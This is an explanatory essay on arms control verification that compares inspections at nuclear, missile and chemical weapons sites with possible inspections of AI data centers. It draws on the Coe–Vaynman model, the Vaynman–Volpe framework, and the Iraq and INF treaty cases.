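# How sensitive AI data centers are compared with nuclear and chemical weapons sites

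## What is inspected at a weapons site, and what would be inspected at an AI data center?

In an arms control agreement, states promise to limit or give up some kind of weapon. They usually also agree on ways to check that the promise is kept, through inspections, sensors, records and intelligence. This checking is called verification, and much of it happens on the territory of the inspected state, called the host state. A host that opens a missile base or a chemical plant to foreign inspectors also lets them see things the agreement does not cover, such as how the base guards its gates or how the plant makes its best-selling product. This is called collateral information, and fear of revealing it is one reason states refuse inspections under agreements they otherwise want.

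In recent years researchers have proposed similar agreements for artificial intelligence, with checks in the data centers where companies build and run AI models. No such agreement or inspection regime exists. We know about weapons sites from some sixty years of practice. For data centers we have only technical analysis, theory, and the recent conduct of governments and companies, so any comparison is partly a forecast.

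### How states check an agreement

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, a United Nations research institute, and VERTIC, a London verification center, lists three purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting compliant states demonstrate their compliance. Rivals may still arm against a state that complies but cannot prove it. The handbook also describes a rule of reciprocity. Each party wants deep access to the others' affairs but can expect only about as much as it grants. A government that drafts an inspection right is therefore also deciding what inspections its own bases and companies must accept.

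The United States has treated an arms control agreement as "effectively verifiable" when it was confident, though not certain, of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress. Someone must still decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation, which the report treats as essentially a political judgment.

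Checking often starts with a declaration, a party's own report of what it has and does. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains why even false declarations help. If a state declares only a national total of missiles, a rival needs to know about many bases to catch a lie, but a single visit can expose one if the state must declare the number at each base.

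States then compare declarations with what they observe through national technical means, which are their own satellites, radars and other sensors, used without the other side's help. The first US–Soviet missile treaties, in 1972, relied entirely on these, and the parties promised not to interfere with each other's sensors. Such bans rule out, for example, jamming a satellite or hiding mobile missiles under nets. The Congressional Research Service notes that both countries would run these systems even without a treaty, because they want the intelligence, whereas on-site inspections exist only where a treaty creates them. It adds that a treaty calls for narrower information than an intelligence service would like. An inspector on site could collect the wider intelligence as well as the information the treaty calls for.

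On-site inspections take several forms. Routine inspections go to declared sites, often at short notice and up to a yearly quota. Much of the work consists of counting items, measuring them with tape and tipping cans to feel their weight. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request, whether or not the host has declared the site. Inspectors can also be stationed at a site long-term. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe thirty Americans who lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. These monitors did not enter the factory. Baker describes fences, sensors and guarded exits where they examined any outgoing object large enough to hold a banned missile.

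The choice of inspectors also matters to the host, because it determines whether collateral information goes first to a rival's officers or to international civil servants. In a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that two-party treaties used inspectors from the other party 95% of the time, while treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution in nearly half of cases.

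### What the weapons regimes count

Under their nuclear missile treaties, inspectors from the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, counted hardware: missiles, launchers, bombers and, under New START, the warheads on a missile. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned one class of missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 and New START of 2010 capped the long-range ones. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives the limits as 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side, with 18 inspections a year. On some visits, inspectors chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles, the shells that carry one warhead each, which the host had covered to hide their details. The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. They never resumed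 them, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

Monitoring for the nuclear test bans means detecting explosions rather than counting stored items, and for some treaties it also means estimating an explosion's size. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but left out underground tests, which seismometers could not always tell from earthquakes. Two later US–Soviet treaties banned explosions above a set yield. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear tests and allow on-site inspections after a suspicious event, but it has never entered into force because some of the 44 states whose ratification it needs have not ratified it. Its monitoring network is operating anyway, with 337 facilities that detect waves in the ground, water and air, as well as radioactive particles.

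The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps track of uranium and plutonium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards, which the IAEA says are meant to verify that nobody misuses nuclear facilities or diverts material from peaceful uses. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what is actually there, take samples, and install seals and cameras. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals for 2025. The original system concentrated on declared facilities, but Iraq came close to a bomb by using secret ones. In response, governments negotiated an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access in the states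 that accept it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemicals and the plants that make them under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with many warfare agents in Schedule 1. According to *Chemical Weapons Inspection*, a guide from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), inspectors at a declared plant check that its work matches the declaration and that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present where none should be. Most of these visits are to ordinary businesses. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 states during 2025, of which 130 were at "other chemical production facilities", a category outside the three schedules.

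### What is in an AI data center

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers. An AI data center holds thousands of AI chips, which are processors that perform enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. A fast network joins the chips into a group called a cluster, so that many can work on one problem. Any job that runs on a cluster is called a workload. The chips use a lot of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat, so the site also needs a large power supply and cooling equipment.

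Two kinds of workload matter most. The first is training. An AI model consists largely of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. At the start of training, these numbers are close to random. The chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from what the developer wants, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this a vast number of times. Each chip does a share of the work and must exchange results with the others before the next adjustment, so a large training run needs thousands of connected chips working together for weeks or months.

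The other is serving, also called inference, in which the developer loads the finished weights onto chips and the model answers users' requests. One copy of a model may need only a small group of chips, and a company can run many copies at once with little traffic between them. The company can use the same chips for either job, and may switch them from one to the other overnight.

Model weights are stored as a file, so anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. A missile base has nothing comparable, because an inspector who studies a missile leaves only with knowledge about it.

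A treaty would monitor compute, meaning the processing capacity of the chips or the amount of calculation they perform, partly because the other ingredients of AI are hard to count. Algorithms and training data are files too, and expertise is in people's heads. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event". It needs power, coordination and chips from a concentrated supply chain, and it leaves evidence before the model is complete. The IAEA made a similar choice. Baker notes that safeguards follow uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step toward a bomb, while designing the bomb is comparatively simple.

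The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. Models can also gain new abilities without further training by using more compute to reason when they are run. Daley accepts both points and defends compute only as a near-term warning indicator.

### A reference case: declared training runs in the United States and China

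What inspectors would see at an AI data center depends on the agreement they are checking, and proposals differ a good deal. Daley gives an example specific enough to compare with the weapons treaties. In it, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips. A run above the threshold is forbidden unless the state has declared it and monitors can follow it. The agreement is meant to give both governments advance warning, and it does not cap how capable a model may become.

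In this design, national law requires AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two states, receives narrowly specified reports of chip use and compares them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it finds a discrepancy, it asks for managed access, a visit under rules that let the host cover or switch off sensitive items while still showing compliance. Daley presents the design as conditional on both sides valuing warning of the other's actions more than the chance to surprise it. A side that expected its short lead to become permanent would have little reason to join. A real regime would also need the cooperation of other countries that host many chips.

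*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that a monitor has to answer to check such an agreement: whether the host's declared uses of compute are accurate, and whether there is any undeclared large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, in a known or hidden data center. The search for hidden sites can begin from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists heat signatures in satellite images, electricity use and customs records among the clues, but notes that a state could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

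Daley lists five things a monitor might ask about at a known data center: the number of chips, how they are interconnected, how heavily they are used, the network traffic, and the training workload itself. The number of chips alone would not show whether a training run exceeded a treaty threshold. For example, a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at 40% of its capacity, and half as many at 20%. If a treaty required owners to declare runs above 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the owner would have to declare the first run but not the second, so the monitor would need to know the utilization as well as the chip count.

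A monitor would also ask how the chips are connected, because the layout indicates whether 10,000 chips could have worked on one model or form ten separate clusters of a thousand. Network traffic helps distinguish training, in which chips constantly exchange data, from serving a model to users. But a developer could split one long training run into several jobs that each fall below the threshold, and power readings and traffic volumes might not reveal that the jobs belong together. To find out, the monitor would want evidence of which code ran, on what data, and from which starting weights. Baker and colleagues describe instruments that might check this confidentially, such as security features inside the chips or devices that tap the network between them, but say that many are still unbuilt or untested against attack.

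Each of these requests would give inspectors access to a site that probably does several kinds of work at once. Daley observes that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Access is also harder to limit because the checks have to work while training is under way. If a monitor finds an illegal run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Monitors would therefore have to be present for months, an arrangement closer to the thirty monitors at Votkinsk than to a New START visit. The Votkinsk monitors could work at the factory gate because a missile has to leave through it on something the size of a truck. Watching the gate would not work at a data center, because training happens inside the building and the finished weights can leave over a cable.

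## Why do states refuse inspections of agreements they want?

Two rivals that each build a thousand missiles may end up with the same balance of power as if each had built a hundred, but having spent more money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to build fewer weapons. They find the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, incomplete. A state that is not cheating can prove it by admitting inspectors, who would miss very little if they could enter any building at any hour. Even a state that intends to comply must therefore have some reason to refuse inspections.

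States refuse these inspections because of collateral information, which is what inspectors learn beyond whether the host is complying. More access makes cheating easier to catch, but it can also reveal information that leaves the host weaker in a later war or arms race. Officials knew about this transparency–security trade-off from the start of the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would let the Soviet Union hide less but would also disclose more American secrets. Moscow was even more suspicious. In a study of verification, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, sums up the early dispute as one in which Washington regarded promises to disarm without controls as empty, while Moscow regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage.

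### The Coe–Vaynman model

Coe and Vaynman describe the problem as a game between two states. State A monitors, and state B may arm. They are dividing something both want, such as territory or influence, which is worth 1 in every round, and the rounds can go on forever. A round has four steps:

1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the stakes. The costly action stands for anything A might do alone to protect its position, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or a weapons program of its own.
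2. B chooses to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, the game ends in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes known at once and strengthens B from then on.
4. If B invested and failed, A finds out with probability τ before the next round. This probability is lower when B is closed and A has only its own spies and satellites, and higher when B is open. A never gets a false alarm.

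Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either puts up with it or responds with war or an arms race. Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A gives it a larger share of the stakes in return. If A catches B cheating, the arrangement ends. Both sides save the cost of arming and fighting, and A can pay B out of the savings. Let S be these savings, and let G be how much better off B would be with new arms than after A had caught and punished it. B keeps its promise if

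δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the prize, minus the cost. The left side is what B risks losing, which is the savings times the chance that A finds out. A can find out because the new weapons appear, with probability λ, or because monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The factor δ is slightly below 1 and discounts the next round.

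The condition holds only if τ is high enough, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The lowest sufficient level, τ_min, is higher when B can arm quickly and when the new arms would matter a great deal. For example, a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of one hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter more when the other side has none.

There is also an upper limit, the security requirement. Let X(τ) be what A could expect from a conflict after monitoring B at level τ. The more A has learned about B, the higher this value may be, and at some point A would do better to use the information than to go on paying B. Let E be what B could expect from expelling the inspectors and arming openly. A deal is possible only if

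1 + δX(τ) + E ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right side is the value of the stakes over all rounds. The left side adds the current round, which the two states share before either can break the deal, to what each could get by breaking it. If that sum is larger than the total, no division of the stakes will satisfy both. The highest level of monitoring that passes this test can be written τ_max, so an agreement with inspections needs

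τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max.

Coe and Vaynman draw three corollaries:

- If A's own spies and satellites already reach τ_min, the two states can make a deal without inspections.
- If inspections reveal nothing useful except whether B complies, a deal is always possible, and the monitoring need not be perfect.
- If A's own means fall short and inspections do reveal other useful things, a deal is possible only when τ_min is no higher than τ_max.

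In the model, fear of cheating prevents an agreement only if inspections would also endanger the host. This holds even if B could build a decisive weapon quickly and A would be slow to respond. Under perfect monitoring, A would see the cheating begin and be no worse placed to respond than if it had never signed, so it loses nothing by trying the deal.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that, compared with keeping the agreement, a state gains 3 by cheating undetected and loses 2 if caught. If the monitor detects cheating with probability p, the state's average gain from cheating is 3(1 − p) − 2p, or 3 − 5p. To make cheating unprofitable, p must therefore be at least 0.6.

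Suppose also that the deal is worth 1 to the host, perhaps because it saves money on weapons, and that inspections expose secrets, doing harm equal to 1.25 times the detection probability, p. The host gains as long as 1.25p is below 1, so it accepts inspections up to p = 0.8. Any detection probability between 0.6 and 0.8 suits both sides.

At another site, the secrets might lie closer to what inspectors must check, so that the harm from exposure is 2.5 times the detection probability. The host then accepts at most p = 0.4, and no level of inspection works for both states, even though the host has no plan to cheat and wants the agreement as much as before. With these numbers, the bargain fails once the harm from exposure exceeds about 1.67 times the detection probability (1 divided by 0.6). Engineers and negotiators could still make it work by making inspections less revealing or by using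 satellites for part of the detection.

The example simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model. Its upper limit is the point at which the host's total losses exceed the value of the deal. In the model, the host refuses deep inspections because it expects that the monitor, once it knows enough, will attack or build up its forces instead of keeping the agreement. A stolen recipe for a profitable drug would count as a loss in the example but would hardly matter in the model, unless the profits helped the thief in a war or an arms race.

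The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits and partly on the country being inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb with a ban on turning that material into a weapon. Production takes place slowly in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, could happen at many military bases, and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to search the bases. A country has less to lose from an inspection if private firms own the relevant sites and newspapers report freely than if the army owns the sites and the government conceals the state of the economy.

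### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent an inspection commission, UNSCOM, to check. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed. Coe and Vaynman argue that both governments would have been better off with a deal in which Iraq disarmed and proved it, and the United States lifted the sanctions and did not invade.

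American intelligence could not have verified such a deal from outside Iraq. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before 1991, and it hid most of its biological program for years afterwards. Outsiders learned the details only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

Inspectors therefore had to go nearly everywhere, including places where a visit endangered Saddam. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and keeping him alive. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, captured by American and allied forces after the invasion, officials discuss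 whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites where inspections endangered Saddam.

One possible remedy is for a neutral organization to take all the access it needs and tell the other side only whether the host complies. The host has to trust that organization to keep everything else secret, and Saddam had good reason not to trust UNSCOM.

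The recordings are good evidence that fear for the regime's safety drove the obstruction. Coe and Vaynman also argue that if inspections had posed no danger to the regime, Saddam would have let the inspectors go wherever they liked, and there would have been no war. This is harder to establish, because Iraq hoped to restart its programs and its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. The case also differs from the model, in which each state knows how much exposure would harm the other. American officials mostly did not see how much the inspections threatened Saddam, and they took his refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, since a host protecting an unrelated secret can look just like one that is cheating.

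### Warships, aircraft and armies between the wars

The great powers of the 1920s and 1930s managed to limit large warships but failed to limit other weapons. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the ships' size, total tonnage and guns, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. The treaties had no inspections and did not need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of a new one before long. A navy might have hidden a small excess in tonnage, but that would not have changed much.

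Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could enlarge its army quickly. France would accept limits on these forces only with inspections. Britain refused inspections because they would have exposed its military weakness. Its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had also promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against Germany, and an inspection would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise. American officials similarly worried that the Japanese would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

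Coe and Vaynman rightly count this as a severe trade-off, but Britain's fear fits their model only loosely. In the model, the host fears that the monitor will attack or outbuild it, whereas Britain feared that a friendly state would stop relying on Britain and that the alliances holding Germany back would then weaken. Collateral information can therefore do harm even when the inspectors come from a friendly state.

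Inspections also might not have worked as well as Coe and Vaynman suggest. They cite the Allied inspectors who supervised German disarmament after the First World War, whom British and French officials thought effective. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, describes the same inspectors less favorably. Germany had 7,000 factories, many able to make both civilian and military goods, and one firm produced artillery under the guise of railway development. The inspectors had to make repeated unannounced visits. Germany tolerated these visits because it had lost the war, and no victorious power would have accepted them.

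Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers could instead have banned the manufacture of all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies alone might have been able to verify this, because they would not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. But every country would have had to do without trucks and tractors. The model leaves out such bargains, in which states give up some civilian use of a technology to make a military limit easier to verify.

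### Distinguishability and integration

Battleships and bombers differ in how easily an outsider can tell them from civilian ships and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe call this distinguishability and judge it by how similar the military and civilian versions look, whether manufacturers develop them in the same way, whether the armed forces station and use theirs differently, and how fast a state could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a monitor has to look more closely to rule out cheating.

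Their other measure, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. They score it separately for military and civilian use, and it depends on how many jobs the technology can do and how cheap it is. Integration determines how much else an inspector sees. A technology with many uses tends to sit next to other equipment. A weakness in one product may also exist in others that share its design, and a visit to a civilian factory can show how much a country could produce in wartime. Where industry uses the technology heavily, the inspector may also learn trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about their military secrets and almost as much about their economic ones.

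The two measures give four combinations:

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to an agreement. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections would reveal a lot, but states can often do without them or restrict them. Examples: warships, aircraft, cruise missiles |
| Military use hard to tell apart | States need intrusive inspections but can usually afford them. Examples: nuclear technology, chemical weapons | The "dead zone", where checks need deep access and deep access reveals too much. Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 |

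Nuclear technology is in the lower left because an enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, but is separate from the rest of the economy and from most of the armed forces. An inspector there learns little about tanks or aircraft. Chemical technology is harder to place because its integration is low in the military, where armies kept chemical weapons in a few special units, but high in civilian industry, which uses chemicals everywhere.

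Vaynman and Volpe tested the scheme on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Because some of these changed over time, there are 29 episodes in total. For example, long-range missiles were hard to tell from space rockets in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. By the end of the decade, it was putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on large, well-known launch pads.

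American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. By then, both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet side kept asking for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but could not prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that the disclosures from inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" to military and civilian activities in space.

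Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. These figures overstate the support for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe proposed it, scored the technologies and judged the fit themselves. They also predict "modest" prospects for two of the four combinations, which is consistent with either a successful or a failed negotiation. Their prediction for the dead zone is more specific, and it holds up reasonably well. Of the five technologies there, only biotechnology produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no verification system and which the Soviet Union violated.

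Vaynman's two papers also explain the same success differently. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say the missiles themselves had become easier to recognize, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that easily distinguished them from space rockets. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so the case cannot show which mattered more. Under either explanation, monitors could check compliance from outside, which is all that a comparison of sites needs to establish.

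### What the theory implies for AI

Vaynman and Volpe end their paper with a pessimistic view of AI. They expect military AI systems to look just like peaceful ones, because any sign of a system's purpose would lie deep in its code. A monitor would need access to the system's inner workings. They also expect AI to spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy, so governments would refuse that access for fear of exposing other weapons and products. AI would then fall in the dead zone, and attempts to limit military AI would fail. They suggest rules about behavior instead, which states could enforce by watching what others do with the technology. They acknowledge that states could respond only after the damage was done.

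This is a forecast, and AI is not among the 24 technologies. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as low in distinguishability and high in integration, which would put them in the dead zone. But they leave both out of the test because chips are components and computers are a means of production, and neither is a weapon in itself. They add that states have had little reason to limit them, so the lack of treaties is weak evidence of whether a treaty could work. Governments that came to fear a rival's AI would have more reason to seek one.

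The forecast also depends on what an agreement would forbid. Vaynman and Volpe consider a limit on military AI, which would require monitors to tell military systems from civilian ones. In Daley's reference case, the United States and China would have to declare every training run above a set size, whatever its purpose. Monitors would need to know how large a run was and whether the state had declared it, but not whether the military or a software company would use the model. This resembles the ban on all mechanized vehicles but is much less restrictive, because companies could go on training models as long as they reported the large runs. Others who apply the scheme to AI are also more hopeful about hardware. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, for example, considers compute the most promising of AI's main inputs for telling civilian work from military.

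A rule that covers all large runs makes distinguishability less of a problem but does not address integration, because inspectors would still have to enter buildings where many kinds of work go on at once. Whether an agreement is possible then depends on how much inspectors must see to measure a run and what else they learn in the process. Both depend on the particular site, so they cannot be determined from a score for AI as a whole.

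### What the theory leaves out

Both papers simplify on purpose. Vaynman and Volpe set aside the balance of power, domestic politics and enforcement to isolate the effect of technology. Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single decision-maker and assume that inspections cost nothing to run and never raise false alarms. They say that a modest number of false alarms would not change their results much, but that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms grow more frequent, because a state that complied might still be punished. This could be a serious problem for a new kind of monitoring with no record of its error rate.

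Integration also can't fully explain which inspections states accept, as chemical and biological weapons show. Vaynman and Volpe score the two technologies identically for the period since 1953, because both had few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use were hard to tell apart. Yet states accepted intrusive inspections for chemical weapons and rejected them for biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by looking at the industries. By the 1990s chemical technology was mature and had few secrets left that would give a competitor a large advantage, while biotechnology companies were still making new discoveries and guarded them closely. How much an inspection exposes therefore depends on how new the secrets are as well as how many there are. It also matters whose secrets they are, since in both cases companies had a say in what their governments would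 accept.

In *The politics of verification*, Gallagher (1999) studied nuclear test ban negotiations from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administrations and concluded that much of the difficulty of reaching agreement lay in domestic politics. Negotiators needed support from coalitions at home as well as from the other country, and people on both sides disagreed about how much verification was enough. Gallagher argues that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy shaped these debates in ways that made stable agreement harder. She expected compromises over verification to keep affecting which agreements governments could negotiate and ratify after the Cold War.

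In the model's terms, the disagreement is about τ_min, the lowest acceptable level of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman derive it from how fast a state could arm and how much it would gain. If Gallagher is right, it also depends on whose votes a government needs. Legislators who distrust the treaty can demand more access than deterrence requires, and those who oppose the limits themselves may reject any amount of access as too little.

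Coe and Vaynman answer that verification becomes a domestic dispute only because the trade-off is severe. If inspections were harmless, the host could grant whatever access the other country's hawks demanded, and the dispute would end. This is a fair reply where extra access does the host almost no harm. Where the harm is serious, each additional demand can break the deal, so it matters a great deal who decides how much access is enough. In such cases the trade-off and domestic politics both help explain the refusal, and domestic politics may have its largest effect at the most sensitive sites.

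Vaynman, who helped create the model, also gives politics a larger part in her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes others less sure of its intentions. States that had relied on an informal understanding then write it down and add light monitoring as a hedge, while states that had expected to be cheated risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring. Unlike Gallagher, who focuses on the votes a government needs at home, Vaynman focuses on what it infers from its rival's politics. If she is right, a host might refuse inspections of a site one year and accept them a few years later, even if nothing at the site had changed.

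### Five questions for comparing sites

Politics varies from one negotiation to the next, but the properties of a site are easier to compare. The theory and its gaps suggest five questions to ask of a missile base, an enrichment plant, a chemical factory or a data center:

1. What can outsiders see without going in? If satellites, spies and public records are enough to deter cheating, as they were for battleships, the host does not have to admit anyone.
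2. What does an inspector have to see to settle the rest? Counting large objects requires much less access than finding out what a machine has been doing for the past three months.
3. What else is in view from there? In Baghdad the office that hid the weapons programs also guarded the president, so inspectors could not examine one job without learning about the other.
4. How easily can someone copy the secret, and how soon does it go stale? Britain's empty stores were worth hiding only until it refilled them. A visitor who learns how a machine works may still need years to build one, while a copied file works as well as the original.
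5. Who owns the secret? A government that exposes its own bases takes the risk and gets the benefit of the treaty. When it opens a private company's site, the company may bear most of the loss.

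## What did inspectors learn at missile bases and missile factories?

Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the intermediate-range missiles of the 1980s were on trucks that could move at night. The United States and the Soviet Union could not verify a ban on them without inspections, and they argued over the extent of inspectors' access until shortly before they signed the INF Treaty in December 1987.

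### The offer that Washington withdrew

During the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, meaning almost unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because, according to Coe and Vaynman, it thought inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons. Visits to its missile factories could also have revealed the design and number of the missiles the treaty would let it keep. Inspections could have exposed American secrets too, including radar, industrial processes and stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard to detect. US officials did not have to take that risk seriously as long as the Soviet Union refused.

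In March 1987 American negotiators asked for inspections and a "permanent presence" at key installations, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*. This time the Soviets accepted, to the Americans' surprise. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified records from both countries, includes a record of a meeting that April at which Mikhail Gorbachev offered the US Secretary of State more thorough verification than Washington was prepared for.

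By August the Americans were scaling back their demands. Time reported in 1987 that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the proposal because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. A Pentagon official told the magazine the idea of Soviets walking around a missile plant owned by Martin Marietta, an American weapons manufacturer, "drove our people up the wall". Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether. President Reagan approved a narrower proposal that withdrew the demand for continuous inspection of Soviet missile plants and sharply limited short-notice visits to suspected sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* describes this as a retreat from a key tenet of his policy.

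The administration's public explanation was that the two sides had now agreed to give up all these missiles worldwide, so no factories or launch sites would be left to inspect. A total ban makes checking easier in one way, because a single missile seen anywhere proves a violation. But this doesn't explain why the FBI and the CIA objected.

Maynard Glitman, who led the American delegation, said in an oral history interview in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016) that whenever his side closed a loophole in the inspection rules, it thought of another. Each new demand on the Soviets also applied to the United States. A White House official called this the "Fruit Loops problem" because, under one draft, the Soviets could have insisted on entering a Kellogg's cereal factory in case someone was building missiles there.

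Glitman doubted that the Soviets meant their more generous offers and thought they were scoring propaganda points. Soviet records suggest a more serious change of mind. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings, found that political leaders had come to distrust the army's objections. The leaders concluded that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, which inspectors might expose without changing the balance of power. No one can say whether Moscow would have honored an unlimited offer, because Washington withdrew its own proposal first.

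The final treaty gave inspectors access to 130 listed sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and 31 in the United States and Western Europe, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the official history of the American inspection agency. Each side could monitor the gates of one factory but had no right to search a suspicious building elsewhere. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* acknowledged that, as a result, inspections could not guarantee that the Soviets had no missile hidden on their territory.

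### Tape measures, scales and neutron counters

Within 60 days of July 1, 1988, each side could send ten-person teams to all the listed sites to check the other's declarations, which included photographs and site diagrams. Later teams watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that the sites had closed, and came back at short notice to check that no missiles had returned. Together, the two countries had the right to more than 340 inspections in the first year.

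The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, a US–Soviet agreement of December 1989 that the Federation of American Scientists has put online, sets out the detailed rules. The host had nine hours to bring inspectors to the site they had chosen. At a missile base, escorts told the inspectors which missiles were there and which were out in the surrounding deployment area. Inspectors could check a closed container only if each of its dimensions was at least 99% of that of a banned item. The host could offer to have the container weighed instead of opening it, and then had to open it only if its weight was at least 97% of the banned item's.

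Under these thresholds, the size of the smallest banned item determined how many containers an inspector could look into. Glitman had one of his last quarrels in Geneva over this. The Soviets wanted to open any container that could hold the smallest stage of the American Pershing II missile, but would not let the Americans open containers just big enough for the smallest stage of the Soviet SS-20. Glitman walked out, and the Soviet negotiator ran after him and conceded the point.

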